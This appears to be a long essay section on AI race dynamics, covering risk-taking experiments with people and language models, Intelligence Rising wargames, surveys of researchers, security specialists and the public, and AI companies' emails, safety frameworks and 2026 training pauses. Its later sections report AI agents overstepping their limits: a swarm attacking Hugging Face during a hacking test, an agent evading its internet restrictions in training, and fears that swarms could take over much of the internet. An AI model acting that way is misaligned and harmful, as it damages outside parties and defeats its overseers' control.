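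Playing unsafe is very tempting even when the maximum risk is 90%. A single unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize instead of half, and carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. But if both players play unsafe every round, each can expect to earn 7 units instead of 59. When the maximum risk is 10%, players earn slightly more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so playing unsafe is reasonable.

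Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but people were no safer at 90%. People did take more risks in the version with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later. Domingos and Han also asked each participant to choose among six gambles, from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to be unsafe in the race.

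Domingos and Han's predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns. They found that the best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. In one of their regressions, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who chose the unsafe option in the first round also tended to choose it later.

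The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is thinner than the paper's title suggests, and it depends on what the players did in the previous round. If both had been safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant, and in a slightly different version of the analysis it isn't significant. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler regression that ignores these differences, players in front tended weakly to take *more* risks. These results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by making unsafe choices, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start.

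The experiment gives stronger support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one rival to another than to the idea that falling behind makes a competitor desperate. Domingos and Han acknowledge that even the evidence for spreading recklessness is only a correlation, since each choice depends on everything that came before it. They also point out that every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for being unsafe.

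Another limit of the game is that a setback hurt only the winner, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would hurt both sides. People might be more careful if their mistakes could ruin a stranger as well as themselves, or less careful if they thought the stranger would probably ruin them anyway. An experiment with a shared disaster would be easy to run and would bear more directly on the models of a race between states.

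### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study that Domingos and Han co-authored, seven language models played the same game in two-player races against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 83% for one of Google's Gemini models.

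These differences are weak evidence of how governments would behave. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead (33% versus 20%). When the prompt gave its company a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed (50% in last place versus 63% in the lead). In a test of whether it understood the game, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the position after a move only 22% of the time. Changing the model or a sentence of the prompt could therefore change the result of an arms race simulated with language models.

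### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Players in a wargame act as governments and companies, and can try things that no experimenter thought of. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

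Each turn covers about two years. A team may take any two policy actions, from subsidising chip factories to blockading an island, and it divides its research effort among projects that advance AI or make it safer. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI, a final roll determines whether it is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

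Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't count how often each thing happened. The table gives the frequencies as they describe them.

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching AGI | In quite a few games |
| The players agreed to slow down or develop AGI jointly | In a few games |
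| Somebody broke such an agreement | Usually |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force | In about a third of the most recent games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| A team delayed deploying AGI because of safety concerns | Never |

The attacks on the leader usually came from a government and a company of the same country acting together. They sometimes hacked the leader's laboratories to halt its research or steal the result, or used armed force. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events, and it often allowed several teams to reach AGI on the same turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up troops, and they suggest this is because teams could do it in secret.

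Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw even a well-run safety effort fail in the last turns because the losing side started a war. That side feared that the winner would dominate the world and impose its values permanently. Better safety research doesn't relieve this fear, which is about what the rival will do if it succeeds.

The facilitators therefore came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that democratic and non-democratic governments will both keep their autonomy, whoever reaches AGI first. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values. After years of running the game, they felt less enmity and were more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries stayed independent, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe. But they admit they don't know what would stop a winner from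 breaking its promise, which is the same problem that makes preventive war possible.

In the games that went well, states usually saw the danger early, built trust over years and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. In some of them, the players paused before reaching AGI to check that it would be safe. Even then, the outcome often depended on a roll of the dice.

### How much the organisers put in

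The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided the outcomes and then wrote about what they had seen. They relied partly on memory, because they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They disclose all this and say they also compared notes regularly, so their three opinions aren't independent.

Intelligence Rising was built mainly for teaching, and one of its purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although they later found that real progress had kept up surprisingly well. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first, so it isn't surprising that companies raced ahead and governments reacted too slowly. In 2023 they added a set of policies for governments to develop, but none of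 the 43 games used it.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Such players already know the story of the race. No team ever delayed deployment when the facilitator offered the choice, which is striking because one might expect these players to be especially careful. But a bad outcome in a game harms no one, and a team that waits may miss the most exciting part.

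Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team in the wargames tended to be at least as serious about safety as the American team, and more predictable. The real Chinese government may behave this way too, but most of the players, including those who played China, came from Europe and North America, so the games show only how Western players imagine it would behave.

The broken agreements have a similar weakness. Teams broke many of them in the closing minutes, when they had little reason to fear retaliation because the game was about to end. Domingos and Han avoided this problem by hiding the length of their race. Real governments don't know which turn is the last, unless they believe superintelligence will end the contest for good. If they do believe that, the wargame's time limit may have made it realistic by accident.

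Wargames can still reveal a move that planners had overlooked, or show that a plan that looks safe on paper frightens the people it is supposed to reassure. If a runner-up attacks in even one game, an official who assumed that a losing state would accept defeat has reason to reconsider. But running 43 games doesn't establish how likely such an attack is in reality.

The games also cannot show whether a guarantee of autonomy would prevent an attack, because the groups that negotiated one may have been more cooperative to begin with and less likely to fight anyway. To test this, the organisers would have to give the guarantee to a random half of the groups and count the attacks in each half. They would also have to make the losing team believe the guarantee, which is the hardest part in the real world.

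## What experts and the public say about risk and racing

Whether someone would build superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival depends on how likely they think a disaster is and how much they would mind losing the race. Pollsters have often asked people about the chance of disaster, but only vaguely about how much they would mind losing.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts asked roughly half of them how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

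AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

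The doubled median probably overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, so on one wording the median had already reached 10%.

Wording also made a large difference elsewhere in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They put the same odds on the automation of every occupation only by 2098, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do their jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, and the question of who chooses to answer, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

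Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the survey's risk estimates are too high. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on methods that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. It is unclear whether these researchers' answers would raise or lower the average.

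The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of self-selection. The organisers asked them nearly the same question before the event began, and the average answer was 50.5%.

Other expert panels used other definitions of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study in which MIT researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds. The experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a bad financial crash could cause losses that large. An earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century.

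In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Nearly two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, but many other researchers also think that AI will probably go well and that the chance of disaster is far higher than anyone would accept from a power station.

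### What American security specialists would accept

The views of security officials matter more than those of researchers, who don't decide whether a country races. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these specialists, 87% had worked for the American government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

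The survey's foreword recalls Arthur Compton's worry about igniting the atmosphere and proposes a "Compton Constant" for AI, the risk policymakers would accept in return for its benefits. Among respondents who gave both their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths, and the acceptable level as the risk respondents would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

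This comes close to measuring whether people would accept the risk, but the 61% includes people whose risk estimate equaled the most they would accept. Someone who expects a 5% risk and would accept 5% might be content to carry on, and such ties are likely because people tend to answer in round numbers.

The limits themselves seem low. Only 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. If the 61% refers to the same estimates, at least about a fifth of respondents must have set their limit below 5%. Those limits are far below the 91% risk that a government with an enmity of 0.9 would accept in the earlier example. The respondents may feel much less enmity, or they may not think that losing the lead in AI would put the United States at China's mercy.

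The respondents also distinguished sharply between loss of control and mass death. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Most of them must therefore think that people could lose control of AI without ten million people dying, at least before 2050, so it would be misleading to quote the 33% as a risk of extinction. The think tank's press release also misstates this median as the share of respondents who expected humans to lose control.

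The survey closed a few days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, so the same people might give higher estimates now. The sample is also unusual, since 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A general who has never thought about loss of control may have a very different limit or no limit at all.

### Whether Americans are becoming more afraid

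Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, and claim that people around the world increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. For evidence of public opinion, they rely on American polls from 2023 and 2025. In one, a YouGov poll from April 2023, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

Later polls don't show a steady rise. In March 2025, 37% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% called it somewhat or very likely. People who think extinction is likely would presumably also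 be concerned about it, so the gap between the two figures is probably due largely to the change of question.

The highest figure comes from Public First's poll of about 2,100 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, made up of 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who thought the risk significant and 26% who thought it moderate. Days before the poll, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's head had called for slower development. Americans probably became more worried in 2026, but the poll may have been taken when their worry was at a peak.

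### Safety, speed and China

Roussel and colleagues also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Bryson Gillette conducted the poll for FLI, questioning 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first received a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% consisted of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once developers had shown they could control it.

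Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this result. But that poll dates from May 2023, and it found that 61% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's future. Someone can believe that and still want their own country to build the technology first.

When respondents to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll rated reasons for and against superhuman AI separately, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. In an FLI press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was apparently counting everyone except the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible, including people who were unsure and the about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it in the normal course of business.

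Two surveys asked Americans how important US leadership in AI is, without asking them to give anything up for it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about a Chinese lead at that level. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from the general rivalry with China rather than from anything about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used verbal categories instead of a numerical scale, and only 43% chose "extremely" or "very" important.

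Other polls made people choose between safety and speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Gallup report questions that didn't name a rival. In July 2024, TIME reported a question that mentioned competition with China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a 2026 poll by the firm Change Research that also mentioned it.

| Source | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
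|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Published July 2024, American voters | A careful approach or a race with China | 75% in each party for care |
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Axios | 2025, US adults | Slow AI that works first time, or fast AI with mistakes | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for, 9% for speed |
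| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Kommersant | September 2026, about 2,100 adults | Pausing advanced AI or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |

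Most Americans want to lead, but most also choose safety when asked to pick between the two. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar pattern in a March poll, although a coalition of artists and musicians who want AI companies to respect copyright paid for it. Support for caution is lower when the question mentions stopping. Eighty per cent would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, but only 48% wanted a pause in Politico's poll. In FLI's poll, 64% favoured an immediate pause, but the question specified that it would last "until safety is proven".

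Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to sell Americans a technology they dislike. The polls partly support this, since mentioning China doesn't seem to turn a majority against regulation. But 77% of Pew's respondents thought American leadership was at least somewhat important, so politicians who invoke China are appealing to something voters care about.

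All these questions are also much milder than the choice that the fear of a rival presents, because none of the polls in the table asked people to weigh a stated risk of extinction against permanent foreign domination. Respondents could take "falling behind China" to mean buying Chinese software, and "mistakes" to mean a chatbot making arithmetic errors.

### Whether rising concern makes a moratorium more likely

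The polls mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is rather than how bad it would be, but likelihood also matters in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Suppose two equally capable governments took the researchers' median answers as the extra risk that racing creates, and racing gave the same head start as before. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a 5% risk would allow a mutual pause only if their enmity was below about 0.13, and a 10% risk only if it was below about 0.26. So if governments shared the researchers' growing concern, a moratorium would be easier to sustain.

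For concern about the risk to prevent a race, the American and Chinese governments would both have to share it, because the less worried one can start a race by itself. Roussel and colleagues write of a global change in perception, but the opinion polls they cite are American. Greater fear among American voters would not reassure officials in Washington about China.

The American government has not simply followed public concern. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign that warnings lead to action, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that President Trump's orders have since prioritized removing barriers to AI over adding restrictions. The case for a trend also relies on interested parties, since two of the moratorium paper's seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which commissioned the 64% poll.

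### What a poll can't tell us about a leader

A person answering a poll can assume that the rival is some way off, but a president deciding whether to race might have just heard from an intelligence agency that the rival will finish in three months. Even if the two have the same values, this changes how much risk they would accept. At an enmity of 0.5, the highest acceptable risk in the earlier calculation was 11% if the rival had a one-in-five chance of building superintelligence, but 55% if the rival was certain to build it. A voter who sincerely prefers safety could therefore demand a race a month later, after learning that the rival is close.

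Leaders could probably find public support for an AI race. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Forecasters that summer, however, put Chinese models about seven months behind. A president who announced an AI gap would confirm what many voters already believed, much as Kennedy did when he warned of a missile gap.

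No published survey seems to have asked the leaders of any country how they rank a rival's victory against extinction. The claim that leaders see these outcomes as almost equally bad is central to the fear of losing the race, but the support for it comes from theory, analogy and the occasional quotation. Respondents to the survey of security specialists weighed American leadership against ten million deaths, which is a related but different trade-off.

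A pollster could measure enmity fairly directly. They would ask a respondent to imagine that a rival was certain to build superintelligence with a 10% risk of disaster, then raise the risk of the respondent's own project until the respondent refused to go ahead. Stopping at 28% would mean an enmity of 0.2, and stopping at 91% an enmity of 0.9. Former officials might well agree to answer, but a serving president would have good reasons to refuse. The rival could infer from a low number that the United States might back down, and a high number would appal voters.

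## What AI companies have said and done

The heads of AI companies have often written about the rivals they fear. Some of the frankest passages are in private emails that became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### OpenAI's founding emails

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and he, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

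In other words, Altman thought someone else would almost certainly build it. By the earlier calculation, if he also thought every project was about equally dangerous, even a slight preference for his own side gave him a reason to build it.

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. In 2016 Elon Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In a 2017 email quoted by Futurism, his OpenAI co-founders wrote that the organization's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one.

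Musk wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive as well as a major shareholder. In the same email, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They thought it foolish to guard against one possible dictator by creating a company that could produce another. Musk called their message the final straw, and Altman became chief executive.

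Musk later founded a competitor, xAI, and several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Within eight years, people who were afraid of one company reaching AGI first had started three more, counting OpenAI. As they had wanted, this made it harder for any one of them to become a dictator. But it also made the race closer and added competitors, which makes disaster more likely in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

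The emails are better evidence of fear than speeches, since their writers didn't expect the public to read them. But Altman was asking for help from a rich man who was known to worry about AI, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger from Google. OpenAI and the lawyers also chose which messages to release.

The correspondence turned to money and staff almost at once. Altman asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, because it sounded as though DeepMind was "planning to go to war" over OpenAI's recruits, according to The Verge Today (2024). By early 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing, according to OpenAI, although Sutskever thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.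 "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", Musk wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). OpenAI had begun as an alternative to a profit-making company, but it now needed investors of its own, who would expect a return whether or not Google remained a threat.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

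This is an unusual promise for a company to make, and if OpenAI kept it, it would end one race. But it covers only a rival that OpenAI itself decides to trust. OpenAI would feel little enmity towards such a rival anyway, so it would have little reason to race. The charter makes no similar promise about a rival that OpenAI considers careless or power-hungry, which is the kind that worried Musk and his co-founders.

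By late 2026, forecasts by Lifland and colleagues suggested that the two-year trigger in OpenAI's charter was close to being met. Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-conscious, had done most to shorten those forecasts through its faster progress. OpenAI did not offer to assist Anthropic. On 30 November it endorsed a competitive ecosystem instead of a race with a single winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's position has a respectable reason behind it, because a merger of the two leading companies would put even more power in a few hands, but it is still hard to reconcile with the charter.

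### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Anthropic's justification for building dangerous technology also starts from the belief that others will build it anyway. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises the company's argument that a laboratory that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, or laboratories that care less will set the standard there.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that developers' choices change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure then pushes other companies to adopt them. He says this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

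His best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies safer as well as hastier. But he offers only his own account as evidence, and candidates have an obvious reason to praise the practices of the company they want to join. Thezvi raises this worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the effects are usually good.

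Amodei admits that the strategy of setting an example for other companies works better from the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". As thezvi puts it, Anthropic is running two races at once, and it draws others into both. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much safer it makes other companies and how much sooner it brings superintelligence, and nobody has measured either effect. Amodei also says the strategy works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for leading, because a company could set an example without advancing the frontier.

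He thinks pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this. The Manhattan Project is a reason to be wary of such promises, since almost everyone working on it carried on after its original purpose had gone.

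### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The companies have also written their competitors into their safety rules. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then requires. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI dealt with the possibility that another developer might release a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, provided that

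- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a competitor's model already helps anyone who asks to design a biological weapon, OpenAI protects few people by making its own model refuse. But the reasoning is weak for loss of control, because every additional system could also escape control.

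The clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI may lower its own to just above a reckless rival's, but no further. If several companies had the same rule, one bad release could lead all of them to lower their requirements. The public announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standards, but OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the overall risk had risen.

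In February 2026, Anthropic made its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, depend more heavily on what rivals do. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In the 2024 version, however, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version dropped the general pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

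Pausing might well do harm if it hands the lead to someone worse, and Anthropic can fairly say that its old pledge ignored this. But its new condition for pausing, that it be well ahead, will rarely be met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If every company pauses only when it is well ahead, nobody will pause in a close race, which is the dangerous kind.

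### Whether competition has shortened testing

Written rules show what a company would be willing to do. Evidence of how much safety work competition has displaced is scarcer and comes mostly from journalism.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, when it had once given them months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly. That spring Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. A press profile copied on Readwise says that Anthropic was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year as competitors rushed out their own models. Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and the profile's writer thought it was not a good time to "tap the brakes".

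Fear of a competitor could explain these reports, but ordinary commercial hurry could explain them just as well. Shorter testing also isn't always worse, since a company may automate work that people once did by hand or reuse tests from an earlier model. Companies have sometimes taken longer, as when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

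The claim that competition has shortened companies' testing of AI models is plausible but poorly measured. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether testing got shorter when a rival announced a release. To do one, a researcher would need to know when each company finished training a model, how many hours people and machines spent testing it, and when the company published the results. Companies keep most of these dates private.

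### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported in mid-September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, dates the restart to 28 August.

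A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

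Anthropic also had accidents. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. In November it delayed a training run.

| Company and start | What it held back | For how long | Cost, as far as anyone has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Release of Mythos | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
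| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | About two weeks | Not stated |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Not stated | A "real competitive cost", but no figure |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Not stated |
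| Anthropic, November | Main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | Half of a three-month lead, if it has one |

Each company took these steps without waiting for a rival to do the same. This is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which nobody can risk slowing down by even a week. But OpenAI was partly fixing something that had already gone wrong. A company whose agents attack strangers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, even if it has no fear of losing control in the long run. A pause before an accident would be better evidence that a company is willing to fall behind.

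Rivals released models around the time of the pauses, but these releases do not show that any company took advantage of another's restraint. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Developing a model takes months, so most of the work on these models must have come before the pauses. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, the month it had planned to start the delayed training run.

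OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much from its two-week pause in August. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, judges that Anthropic struggled from July to September compared with OpenAI and others. Two weeks may be too short to matter, and if so, the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if restraint set it back.

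### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Some employees of AI companies wanted more than separate pauses and called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to when he set out his own plan. The letter doesn't commit any company to anything, but employees can put pressure on companies that compete for them. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving AI.

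On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk.

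His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators, working inside the company, about the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Of Amodei's steps, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They could tell each company whether the others were keeping an agreement, which a company in a trust dilemma needs to know before it can safely hold back, but they would not slow anything down directly. Amodei's other steps require rivals or governments to act too. Anthropic told investors much the same in a filing, which thezvi reads as saying that pacing beyond the evaluators works only if the whole industry does it.

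Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. On 13 September he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin. Hassabis also supported a slower pace, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

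Musk first responded to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much smaller concession than it seems, because withholding a model protects the public from misuse but still lets the developer use it to build a better one. Withholding also hides progress from competitors, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it harder for firms to restrain themselves.

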